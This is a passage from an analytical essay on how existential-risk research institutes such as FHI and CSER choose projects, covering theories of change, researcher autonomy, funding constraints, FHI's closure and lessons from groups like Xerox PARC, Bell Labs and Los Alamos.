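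Michael Aird, who opened the thread, suggested that the ideal might be to write a theory of change and consult it often, without requiring every project to fit it. He worried that an organisation could otherwise focus on the paths to impact it had written down and neglect work that seemed worthwhile for reasons that were harder to explain.

### Cotton-Barratt's reasons for staying vague

In his 2020 question-and-answer session, someone asked Cotton-Barratt whether FHI or its Research Scholars Programme had an explicit, shared theory of change. He had started the programme with an implicit one. Part of it was that he felt fairly sure there was something valuable to do in this area, and that trying would help him find out what.

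He had told colleagues and scholars as much of this as he could put into words. Others who became important to the programme had since formed their own implicit theories, and they made some time to compare them. He expected that agreeing on an explicit version would make more sense as the programme matured.

Cotton-Barratt saw two advantages in an explicit theory. People can coordinate more easily on priorities and the reasons for them, and they can criticise the plan or notice mistakes in time to correct them. He also saw two disadvantages:

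- The best written version may be "dumber than your real internal sense of it", so it may be better to follow the internal sense. He thought this was at least distantly related to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.
- If decisions do follow the internal sense, presenting the written version as the theory of change can mislead people.

He thought FHI's theory was even less explicit than the programme's. He guessed that Nick Bostrom also disliked these disadvantages, perhaps more strongly than he did, but he called this speculation, and it is weak evidence of Bostrom's reasons. He admitted that the disadvantages resonated with him emotionally and might lead him to favour vagueness too much. He had sometimes been glad when people pushed him to state his best guesses.

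The first disadvantage is a good argument against enforcement. A scholar shouldn't have to abandon a project that an experienced adviser thinks is promising just because the adviser can't explain every step. This is close to Polanyi's view that scientists know more about their methods than they can write down. But people's internal sense can be worse than they believe, and trying to write it down is one of the few ways to find out. That matters more for a programme whose benefits might take decades to appear, because mistakes will be slow to show. The institute also loses a person's internal sense when that person leaves.

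The second disadvantage is easier to deal with. An institute can publish its theory as a best guess and say that it will sometimes make exceptions. The institute would mislead readers only if it let them think that the theory determined every decision.

### How other organisations answered Aird

In July 2020, Aird, who had recently worked at the strategy research organisation Convergence, asked whether research organisations made diagrams of their theories of change, whether more should, and whether they should publish them. At first he knew of only two that had, Convergence and the Happier Lives Institute, but by December he had found six.

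Convergence's diagram left out most of the arrows between particular activities and the outcomes they should bring about, partly because there were so many. This made the diagram easier to read, but a critic would want to test the missing arrows, because each one is a claim that an activity will lead to an outcome.

Max Daniel wanted nearly all organisations to plan explicitly, but he thought a plan added little to decisions they are prompted to make, such as whether to accept an invitation to speak. He distinguished these from decisions that nobody will prompt an organisation to make, and gave two examples he had seen of the second kind. One programme wanted to assess its impact after several years, but had never recorded how its target audience was doing at the start. The managers of another programme realised after some months that they had designed it for people like themselves.

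Lukas Gloor, the main sceptic, preferred a shorter process in which one person would write up what could be improved, and the core staff would then pick the most important non-obvious questions, discuss them and record what to do. He agreed that diagrams probably become more useful as an organisation grows. He and Daniel both wanted staff to discuss strategy deliberately, so they disagreed mainly about how formal the process and its documents should be.

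Gloor's experience is an example of analysing strategy in writing without publishing or enforcing the result. He once scored several intermediate goals, such as money, influence on society and contacts with other organisations, by how useful they would be in different possible futures. The exercise clarified his objections to his organisation's strategy at the time. It changed little at first, but in 2017 the organisation made major changes that strongly reflected his conclusions. He kept the analysis private because it was unpolished and because outsiders might think it treated people as means to an end.

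Requiring this format can produce many useless documents. Matt Lerner had worked with one of the ten largest American foundations, which expressed everything in diagrams of this kind. The diagrams helped busy staff explain proposals to one another, but he also saw pages filled with small boxes and arrows. He had the impression that staff drew diagrams even where they made no sense, because their leaders had ordered it. He still thought diagrams were valuable if people used them sparingly, with perhaps no more than twenty boxes.

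Another contributor to *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams* offered a less flattering explanation for why such diagrams are rare, at least outside effective altruism. A diagram might show that someone's favourite work doesn't help much, which could endanger funding and jobs, so people may prefer not to make one. An outsider who finds no published theory can't tell whether the organisation has a subtle one, as Cotton-Barratt thought he had, or is avoiding the question.

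Nobody in the thread compared similar organisations with and without a written theory.

### The 2019 dispute over CSER's report

CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), a public version of a report to the centre's management board, covered work as varied as advice to the United Nations on AI and an art exhibition about existential risk. When the centre posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum that April, readers asked about two items with no obvious connection to human extinction.

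One was the appointment of the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management board, to lead a UK government review of biodiversity and economic growth. CSER initially answered that biodiversity loss contributes to existential risk. A commenter called John disagreed, pointing out among other things that a paper CSER had cited in support concluded that extinctions were "perhaps not an existential risk".

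Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of CSER, replied that the centre had no official position and that he personally leaned towards the paper's view. Biodiversity was a small part of CSER's work. John answered that politicians pay limited attention to existential risk, so an influential person who promotes a lesser problem may distract them from the real dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh said his experience with policymakers was different. He thought they could care much more about existential risk, and that good work on problems they already recognised would show them that people who study extinction are useful and trustworthy.

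The other item was a report on business school rankings by David Pitt-Watson and Ellen Quigley, a new postdoctoral researcher at CSER. They argued that many rankings relied on simple measures such as graduates' salaries and paid less attention to what schools taught. A reader asked what this had to do with existential risk. Haydn Belfield answered for CSER that climate change contributed to that risk, and that teaching sustainability might change how the next generation of business leaders behaved.

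The reader thought this was a very long chain and identified four assumptions in it:

1. Climate change is a relatively large contributor to existential risk. The reader had seen a presentation of a forthcoming CSER article, and had understood it to claim only that the contribution was not negligible.
2. Making businesses more sustainable is a relatively effective way to address climate change. This was possible, but there were many alternatives.
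3. Teaching more sustainability in business schools makes businesses more sustainable. Campaigns aimed at companies, or carbon taxes, seemed more direct.
4. Changing the rankings changes what schools teach. The reader accepted this one.

The reader accepted that the project might have taken little effort, but worried that it was not a great use of time. They also accused CSER of encouraging the "good-by-association fallacy", the mistake of reasoning that a project must be a good use of resources because it addresses an important problem.

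Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Quigley had done most of the work in 2018 for a project at Cambridge's Judge Business School, when she was an outside collaborator of CSER. She joined the centre's payroll part-time in January 2019, the month the report came out. He was happy to add CSER's name because the work was good, fell within the centre's remit, had a well-considered aim, and might bring useful contacts and a better reputation. Quigley had since moved to other projects. CSER might have her supervise someone on a follow-up, but only if it received money it couldn't otherwise spend on existential risk.

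He then gave three general reasons why a centre might take on indirect projects. There may be good evidence that an indirect approach will work, alone or alongside other activities. The project may build contacts and credibility with organisations that will matter later. It may also teach researchers how to deal with governments and other institutions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a centre can't always choose freely. Some funders attach conditions, and some centres get part of their money from people who don't share their focus on existential risk. Researchers also need to keep a good reputation in their home disciplines to be effective in existential-risk work. He thought these constraints were probably strongest in universities.

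The reader replied that outsiders find it hard to evaluate an organisation's reasons for choosing a project, and that reporting direct and indirect projects together can make the indirect ones look better than they are. They had not meant to accuse CSER of misunderstanding how to prioritise. They accepted that most such organisations would have a mixture, but said this didn't show that CSER's mixture was the right one. They also worried that a lot of indirect work could dilute the term "existential risk", even if it brought the field into the mainstream sooner.

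### How convincing each side was

The reader was right that outsiders lacked the information they needed. CSER's list of highlights included having "produced a report on business school rankings", and outsiders learned only from the comments that Quigley had mostly finished it for another part of the university before CSER employed her. This strengthens the complaint about credit but greatly weakens the one about wasted time, because the project took so little of CSER's time. CSER did mention elsewhere in its report, though, that a centre at the Judge Business School jointly funded her work.

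There was also more evidence for the early steps in the chain than for the middle ones. Four days after Quigley presented the report at events in Davos and Shanghai, the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its rankings. The speed of the response suggests that the newspaper may already have been considering a review, and CSER claimed only to have contributed. The deans of the Judge Business School and Fordham University's Gabelli School of Business signed CSER's *Letter in the Financial Times on business school rankings*, which shows that people who run business schools took the idea seriously. Nobody offered comparable evidence that a change in teaching would alter what graduates did at work.

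On the first assumption, the later book chapter *Existential Change* argues that climate change's contribution to catastrophic risk looks larger when researchers consider whole scenarios in a world already marked by inequality and distrust, not just the direct effects of a given amount of warming. This is a reason for an existential-risk institute to study climate change, but a much weaker reason for it to study business schools.

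Ó hÉigeartaigh was unwilling to spend CSER's most flexible money on a follow-up, which showed that the centre had thought about the project and could rank it against others. His three general reasons are harder to assess. Almost any respectable project brings contacts, credibility or experience, so these reasons are of little use unless they sometimes lead a centre to turn something down. The follow-up is the only example in the thread. He gave no case in which credibility from indirect work later helped CSER reduce an existential risk, though one would have been hard to prove.

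The constraints explain why a centre does some of its indirect work, but they don't show that the work is worthwhile. Suppose a researcher must spend 40% of her time on papers for her own discipline, leaving 60% for work on existential risk. The papers are worthwhile if the standing they give her makes her existential-risk work at least 1.7 times as effective as it would otherwise be. This seems plausible for a biologist who advises a health ministry, but less so for someone whose only readers are other existential-risk researchers.

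Funders who do care about existential risk can constrain researchers too. In *Democratising Risk*, the post announcing her paper with Kemp, Cremer described painful disagreements before publication, including one about whether effective altruist funders would decline to fund the two of them and their institutions. A centre with only such funders might do less work on business schools, but its researchers might also hesitate to criticise the field.

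### What an institute could publish

An institute could ask each researcher to publish a few lines about every indirect project after she chooses it. The table lists five questions she could answer and shows how much CSER told readers about the rankings project in 2019.

| Question | In CSER's original report | After readers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work, and who paid? | Quigley, jointly funded by a centre at the Judge Business School | She had mostly completed it before CSER paid her |
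| How might it reduce existential risk? | No explanation | By changing business leaders' effect on the climate, and perhaps through contacts and reputation |
| Which step is most likely to fail? | No answer | No answer from CSER, though the reader suggested several |
| What would probably have happened without it? | No answer | No answer |
| Will the institute do more of it? | No answer | Only with money it couldn't otherwise spend on existential risk |

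The institute would require researchers to answer but could not reject a project because the answers were weak. It would have to accept "my grant requires this", "I need a paper in my own discipline" and "I don't know yet" as answers, because otherwise researchers would have a reason to invent a path to impact. Some would find the task easy, as Maas was already doing something similar for his own work. CSER had 28 people in 2022. If each spent two hours on each of two projects a year, the total would be 112 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time.

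A centre's reasons for choosing a project are sometimes too awkward to publish. For example, it may help a ministry with biodiversity mainly so that the ministry will listen to it about engineered pandemics. The centre could instead publish the share of staff time that goes to direct work, indirect work and work that funders require, without saying which projects fall into each category. Outsiders could then judge the balance. If indirect work takes up a tenth of staff time, the centre loses at most a tenth of its effort even if all of that work is useless, but it needs a much better argument if the share is more than half.

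Publishing would still put some pressure on researchers. A researcher whose contract is about to end may avoid a project with an embarrassing answer to the third question, even if the director has promised not to interfere. The director could reduce this pressure by asking at renewal whether the researcher had been candid about the risks, and ignoring how impressive her original chain looked.

The University of Cambridge's undated page *Existential risk* gives much less detail than this. It credits CSER with leading governments, policymakers and AI businesses worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it, but it doesn't explain how this happened or give evidence. It also credits the team with creating a parliamentary group on future generations. CSER's 2019 report said that Cambridge students had set up the group, with CSER researchers as mentors.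 The two descriptions are compatible if the mentoring was essential, but they give very different impressions of what would have happened without CSER.

Parts of the 2019 report were easier for an outsider to check. CSER and FHI researchers had sent advice on AI to a United Nations panel, which chose it from more than 150 submissions as one of five to highlight. Anyone can check that, and CSER added only that the advice might influence policymakers. In the next item, CSER said it had helped to influence the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, "affecting behaviour across Europe". To check that, a reader would have to know which passage of the guidelines changed because of CSER's advice, and which companies then acted differently.

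## What past research groups show

FHI was the longest-running existential-risk institute that let its researchers choose most of their projects. The fullest account of it is by Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed in 2024. He calls his account an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete, and some former colleagues dispute parts of it.

### An opportunistic agenda and the grants behind it

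In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute pursued an "opportunistic research agenda". He meant that it would concentrate on questions that people could usefully analyse and on which new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future. These two conditions roughly match *p*, the progress a researcher would make, and *v*, the value of that progress. An agenda like this lists no topics, so researchers choose their own using its criteria.

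Funders chose some of FHI's early topics. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Staff tried to produce the promised deliverables while keeping time for the questions they cared about more. By July 2007 they had produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's mission.

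Sandberg quotes a comment from inside the institute that private donors might decide not to give after seeing the less relevant work staff had done to win academic grants.

Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. Sandberg thought the research was useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it on. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sandberg still found the subject fascinating. This is slight evidence against the claim that people need to choose a question themselves to do good work on it, though Sandberg may be unusually easy to interest.

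### The chapter that became a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing because the subject was much deeper than he had expected, and it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote related papers. As AI became one of its main subjects, the institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

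Nobody could have written this agenda in advance. If a manager had held Bostrom to his outline, he would have produced only a chapter. But Bostrom was the director, so he could change his plans without permission and hire people to follow up what he found. A junior researcher who spent five years on one chapter would have needed at least one new contract. The episode therefore supports giving people freedom to explore, but it also shows how far a leader's own interests can steer an institute that assigns few projects.

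Another surprise came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked in a programme on future technology that began in 2011. Their new way of estimating which jobs machines could do led to the widely cited claim that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. Sandberg adds that many people misunderstood this claim.

By 2016 FHI's website listed three criteria for the questions FHI pursued. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and FHI had to have some idea of how to answer it or at least gain a useful insight. Neglect was the main addition to Bostrom's 2006 version, and it brought the criteria close to the scale, tractability and uncrowdedness that people use to rank causes. Two researchers could still apply the criteria honestly and choose different topics.

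### Nearly unrestricted money

FHI's main funding before 2016 came to roughly £4.4 million, mostly from the Oxford Martin School, which the entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times the earlier total.

This money was only partly unrestricted, contrary to Sandberg's description. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the earlier grant as general support, mainly for financial reserves and new staff, but the total included money to hire the biosecurity researcher Piers Millett. For the larger award, Open Philanthropy named three areas: AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts of that award were for the Research Scholars Programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy thus helped decide which teams would grow, but left the choice of individual projects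 to FHI.

FHI staff could now create their own subgroups with wide autonomy. These included a biosafety team, a group working on population ethics, and a project on policy priorities run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The largest was the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe joined FHI to establish in 2017. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's administrative restrictions and became GovAI. FHI's staff had peaked at about 40 shortly before the pandemic.

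Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's finances support his point about large sums, because the faculty limited and then froze hiring, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

### Selection in place of direction

Bostrom influenced FHI's research mainly by choosing the researchers. He told Ough that he had looked for "brainpower especially", and for a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. He compared his staff to jewels and wanted to build a setting for them with as few distractions as possible. The researchers did not have to teach, and over time they faced less pressure to publish conventionally.

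The institute selected people a second time when their contracts ended. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI used short contracts to take a chance on people who might not work out. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% were offered an extension. If every contract lasted two years and 30% of people stayed on each time, the average stay would be just under three years, and only about one person in eleven would stay for more than four.

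Under this arrangement, a leader judges a person after two years of work rather than a project from its proposal. This is probably easier because the leader can read the person's work, and grant reviewers' record gives little reason to trust judgements of proposals.

Sandberg thought short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists. Replying to Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that such contracts also exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a tenured post for a temporary one, and he didn't think this made them careerists. Another reader worried about the effect on people's mental health and suggested that a future institute could be set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security. That seems a better solution where possible, since FHI used short contracts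 mainly because of a university rule about dismissal.

FHI held very few planning meetings. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg says that he often learned about new work from the institute's large shared whiteboards. When someone tried out a calculation there, colleagues would stop to criticise it, and some of these conversations became long collaborations. This resembles Polanyi's helpers watching one another fit pieces into a jigsaw, but it worked only for people in the building. Bostrom also used a whiteboard to keep a running score of how FHI was doing, though he told Ough that the score's workings were "shrouded in mystery".

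Hiring and keeping people who fit in well also risks narrowing an institute's thinking. Sandberg suspects that FHI's members developed a shared view of the world and the future that needed more constant challenge. His remedy was to have more institutes that think differently, which would help the field but leave each institute with its own blind spots.

### Too little management

Sandberg says that FHI gave minimal weight to structure, process, plans and hierarchy, and that this sometimes backfired. He thinks a growing organisation needs to replace informal arrangements with more structure, without becoming bureaucratic or leaving leaders unable to delegate. He believes FHI "somewhat failed" to do this.

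Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism while FHI was still open, in a letter he wrote to Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021 and later showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles over five years and was at times Bostrom's assistant, remembered knocking on his door only seven or eight times. Senior staff later discussed having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute, but they never made the change.

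These complaints are about management. Sandberg did not blame FHI's problems on researchers choosing the wrong projects, and neither did Cotton-Barratt, according to Ough's account of his letter. A chief executive could have handled budgets, contracts and communication without choosing anyone's topic, so FHI's troubles are a much stronger reason to hire managers than to direct research. Still, researchers who choose their own work need someone to consult, and a director whom staff hesitate to disturb can't give them much advice.

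### The conflict with Oxford

FHI closed because of a conflict with the university. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

Short contracts made FHI's hiring freeze much more damaging. If an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts and extends 30% of them, it will have 12 people after two years without hiring. FHI shrank more slowly, partly because the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but by June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017.

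University administration could also block a project that a researcher had chosen. Jan Kulveit had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to expand it to the whole world. A philanthropist offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

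People who were there disagree about who was to blame:

- Sandberg thought FHI had outgrown its place in Oxford, had neglected university politics and had misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.
- Carrick Flynn, who once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, said that Oxford killed FHI.
- Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty during four years at FHI, thought Bostrom's poor management of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. He also said that the breakdown was not one-sided.

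In the LessWrong discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, one commenter blamed FHI's growth, having heard that the university disliked how many junior people FHI hired. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story.

Oxford has given few details about why it closed FHI. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In 2023 the university had suspended him while it investigated an email about race that he wrote in 1996. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and, according to Bostrom, told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public.

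One explanation does concern the research agenda. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Freeing researchers from ordinary academic pressures may therefore have made FHI less useful to its host. Ough contrasts FHI with GPI, which belonged to the same faculty and did more conventional academic work. GPI outlasted FHI by only about 15 months.

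### What FHI produced

Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed 14 ideas for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. They include information hazards, which are harms that can come from spreading true information, and the unilateralist's curse, which is that when any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. Moorhouse also credited FHI with helping to start the field of AI governance. Another commenter thought an ordinary philosophy faculty would find the list of papers short for nearly two decades of work.

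Sandberg thinks it is too early to judge FHI's value. Even if Moorhouse is right about all 14 ideas, they don't show that researcher autonomy produced them. FHI entered a nearly empty field, where early work tends to add most, and a more directed institute that started in 2005 might have done equally well. One member told Sandberg that FHI depended on rare, well-suited people and a particular culture rather than on its organisational structure. If so, another institute could copy FHI's freedom and get very different results.

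### Seven famous research groups

Stefan Torges looked outside this field to find out what makes some research teams unusually influential. He studied two academic reviews and seven groups that had changed either their field of research or society. He did part of this work for the Effective Altruism Foundation, a research group and grantmaker in Berlin.

| Group | Shared aim | How people came to work on projects |
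|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation, from 1948 | Keep the United States ahead through nuclear strategy | The military commissioned research, but researchers had a lot of freedom to refuse assignments |
| Santa Fe Institute, from 1984 | Understand complex adaptive systems | Researchers organised their own groups and projects |
| Computer Science Lab at Xerox PARC, in the 1970s | Build the office of the future | Researchers chose which projects to join |
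| Basic research at Bell Labs, mainly 1925 to 1982 | Make the telephone network better or cheaper | Scientists chose their own research within that aim |
| Skunk Works, from 1943 | Build advanced military aircraft for Lockheed's customers | Managers ran fixed teams |
| Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945 | Build an atomic bomb | Leaders ran a large hierarchy |
| Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky | Study how people's judgements depart from rational choice | The two psychologists developed their ideas together |

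Torges concluded that researchers in such teams seem to do best when they can choose their projects and collaborators within a shared vision. He thought that leaders should generally avoid imposing individual targets and that flat hierarchies suit small teams.

Los Alamos and Skunk Works are the clearest exceptions. Both were engineering projects with definite products, and many people's work had to fit together. Los Alamos had more than 3,500 staff in 1945, so some hierarchy was inevitable. Both groups could also test what they built and quickly see whether it worked. This kind of feedback helps a manager learn which approach is useful, which makes direction less risky. Someone studying how to prevent extinction rarely gets such feedback, so an existential-risk institute has less reason to copy these two groups, except on projects with a clear end product.

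Los Alamos had a centrally controlled goal, but it pursued more than one approach and allowed open discussion of how to reach that goal. It developed two different bomb designs and, with far fewer people, did early research on a third kind of weapon. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded his military superior, who worried about secrecy, to let ideas circulate freely within the laboratory.

In the freer groups, leaders still shaped the work through hiring. At PARC, Bob Taylor hired people who broadly shared his vision of networked personal computers or whom he thought he could persuade. Applicants gave a talk to the whole laboratory and faced harsh questions, and nearly everyone had to agree before Taylor hired them. Once hired, they had one compulsory laboratory meeting a week. This is similar to FHI's approach, except that PARC's staff shared the power to choose new hires.

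Freedom to choose projects didn't guarantee that anyone would use the results. PARC's researchers developed much of modern personal computing, but Xerox failed to sell most of it, with the laser printer as the main exception. Bell Labs had separate divisions to turn basic discoveries into products and manufacture them. This resembles Aghion and colleagues' model, in which researchers have freedom at the early stages of a project and are directed at the later ones.

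### What the team studies measured

The larger of Torges's two academic sources is a 2009 meta-analysis by Hülseger, Anderson and Salgado. It combined 104 studies of innovation in workplace teams of all kinds, covering about 50,000 people. The table gives some of the average correlations it found between team characteristics and innovation, with 95% intervals to show how uncertain each average is.

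| Characteristic | Correlation with innovation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vision: members understand the team's goals and are committed to them | 0.493 | 0.355 to 0.631 |
| Support for innovation, including money, equipment and encouragement | 0.470 | 0.407 to 0.533 |
| Interdependent goals: members rely on one another to reach their goals | 0.276 | 0.118 to 0.434 |
| A say in decisions, combined with feeling safe in the team | 0.148 | 0.080 to 0.216 |

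Shared vision has the strongest relationship of the 15 characteristics in the meta-analysis. However, the correlation seems to vary widely, falling between 0.13 and 0.86 in an estimated 80% of settings. The figure for interdependent goals comes from only five studies.

A team can agree on its goals whether a manager assigns the projects or its members choose them, so the result for vision isn't clear support for direction. PARC, for example, had a strong vision and let its researchers choose their projects. The result for interdependent goals is more relevant to the case for coordination, though colleagues can decide to rely on one another without a director telling them to. Only the last row concerns who makes decisions, and it combines that with trust between colleagues.

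The direction of causation is also doubtful. Most of the studies asked team members to describe their own teams. Members of a team that has just succeeded may be more likely to remember everyone agreeing on the goals.

Torges's other source, a 1992 review by Bland and Ruffin of about 80 studies from 1963 to 1990, is specifically about research groups. Bland and Ruffin listed 12 characteristics of productive groups, including few levels of hierarchy and a strong say for researchers in goals and policies. They thought the evidence for a strong say was particularly consistent. This is not quite evidence for researcher autonomy, because a collective decision can still bind a researcher who disagrees with it.

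Bland and Ruffin also warned against giving researchers too much autonomy, meaning no organisational goals and no help in setting their own, which they said harms newcomers in particular. They recommended that researchers set personal goals together with leaders and colleagues, keeping the organisation's goals in mind. FHI tried to do roughly this for its research scholars, though the scholars were not always satisfied.

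### What Torges planned to change

Torges listed lessons for his foundation's own research team, which studied how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. He wanted it to keep giving researchers as much freedom and practical support as possible, but said the review had mainly confirmed what he already thought. The review changed his mind more about remote work, which was common on the team. He now thought it had greater drawbacks than he had realised and wanted to create a shared research office.

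He also planned to put more effort into making researchers feel safe to disagree, though he wasn't sure how. The team had good leaders and good researchers but nobody who was both, so he wanted existing staff to gain experience in the role they lacked. He became slightly less keen on academic posts without tenure because of their incentives and duties outside research. He gave no results showing whether these plans worked.

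Torges guessed that the best size for such a team was under 15 people, but he would not have been very surprised if it were about 100. FHI peaked at 40 people, between those numbers, so his guess doesn't settle whether it grew too large.

### Hamming's dissent

Torges thought it very plausible that researchers do best when they have nothing to do except research and can easily get everything they need. But Hamming argued in his 1986 talk *You and your research* that people are often most productive when working conditions are bad. Physicists at Cambridge, for example, had done some of their best work in little more than shacks. When Bell Labs would not give Hamming a large staff of programmers, he began looking for ways to make computers write programs themselves.

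Hamming's harshest example was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gives eminent scholars time to think. He believed it had ruined more good scientists than any other institution, judging by their work before and after they arrived. But their later work would look worse even if the institute had no effect, because it appoints people after unusually good work, and few people can repeat their best work. Hamming also thought that early fame makes scientists unwilling to start on small problems, which could explain a decline at any institution.

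He did not want everything to be scarce. When he needed more computing capacity, he told disappointed colleagues to complain to their vice-president, and he eventually got it. His examples suggest that a shortage can push an inventive person towards a better problem, but he chose them from people who succeeded, so they would leave out researchers who gave up for lack of equipment.

Hamming accepted that beginners may have little control over their work. But once researchers are moderately successful, he said, more people want results from them than they can satisfy, so they gain some power to choose their projects.

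Hamming described a military client who demanded an answer by Friday. Hamming wanted to deliver it on Monday because he had already promised the computer to other scientists, but his boss, Sergei Schelkunoff, overruled him. Hamming finished on time, then sat with Schelkunoff and watched the client go home without the results. On Monday the client admitted that he had not worked over the weekend. After that, Schelkunoff let Hamming set his own deadlines. Schelkunoff had formal authority throughout, but Hamming knew more about which work was urgent and found a way to prove it.

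Hamming also saw a danger in leaving researchers alone. He had noticed that people who worked with their office doors closed got more done at first, but after ten years no longer quite knew which problems were worth working on. People with open doors were interrupted more but picked up clues about what mattered. He admitted that he couldn't prove cause and effect. He spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his time, on large questions about where his field was going. An institute could set aside the same time for all its researchers without assigning their projects.

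### How much a list of successes can prove

Torges chose groups that were already famous, partly by asking people which ones had been influential. This makes it hard to tell what caused their success. Suppose 300 research groups let their researchers choose what to work on, 100 directed them, and every group had a 2% chance of becoming famous. On average, six of the free groups and two of the directed ones would become famous. Someone who studied only those eight would find that three-quarters were free, even though freedom had no effect on a group's chance of becoming famous.

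Torges acknowledged that he had a tiny sample and no control group. He also left out several groups he had considered, mainly because he could find too little about how they worked. One of these was the Institute for Advanced Study, which Hamming thought had made scientists too comfortable.

A group's influence is also different from its external impact. Torges thought that others would eventually have made discoveries like those of Bell Labs and the Santa Fe Institute, but considerably later. RAND shaped American nuclear strategy, and people still dispute whether it did so for the better. Los Alamos achieved its goal by building the first nuclear weapons, and existential-risk researchers now worry about such weapons.

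A famous case can still disprove a sweeping claim without a control group, because one good counterexample is enough. Los Alamos and Skunk Works show that assigning people to fixed teams doesn't always prevent major advances. PARC and Bell Labs show that an organisation can have a clear purpose without assigning every project.

Some of what insiders say about FHI also holds up, because they saw it directly. Sandberg knew which work staff had done to satisfy grants, so his evidence that restricted money pulled researchers away from their preferred questions is fairly strong. His admission that FHI outgrew its informal structure is credible partly because he was fond of the place, and Cotton-Barratt had complained of poor delegation three years earlier. The Santa Fe Institute, which had no formal hierarchy, had similar trouble. Decisions were sometimes made late or without people who should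 have had a say, because nobody felt responsible for making them.
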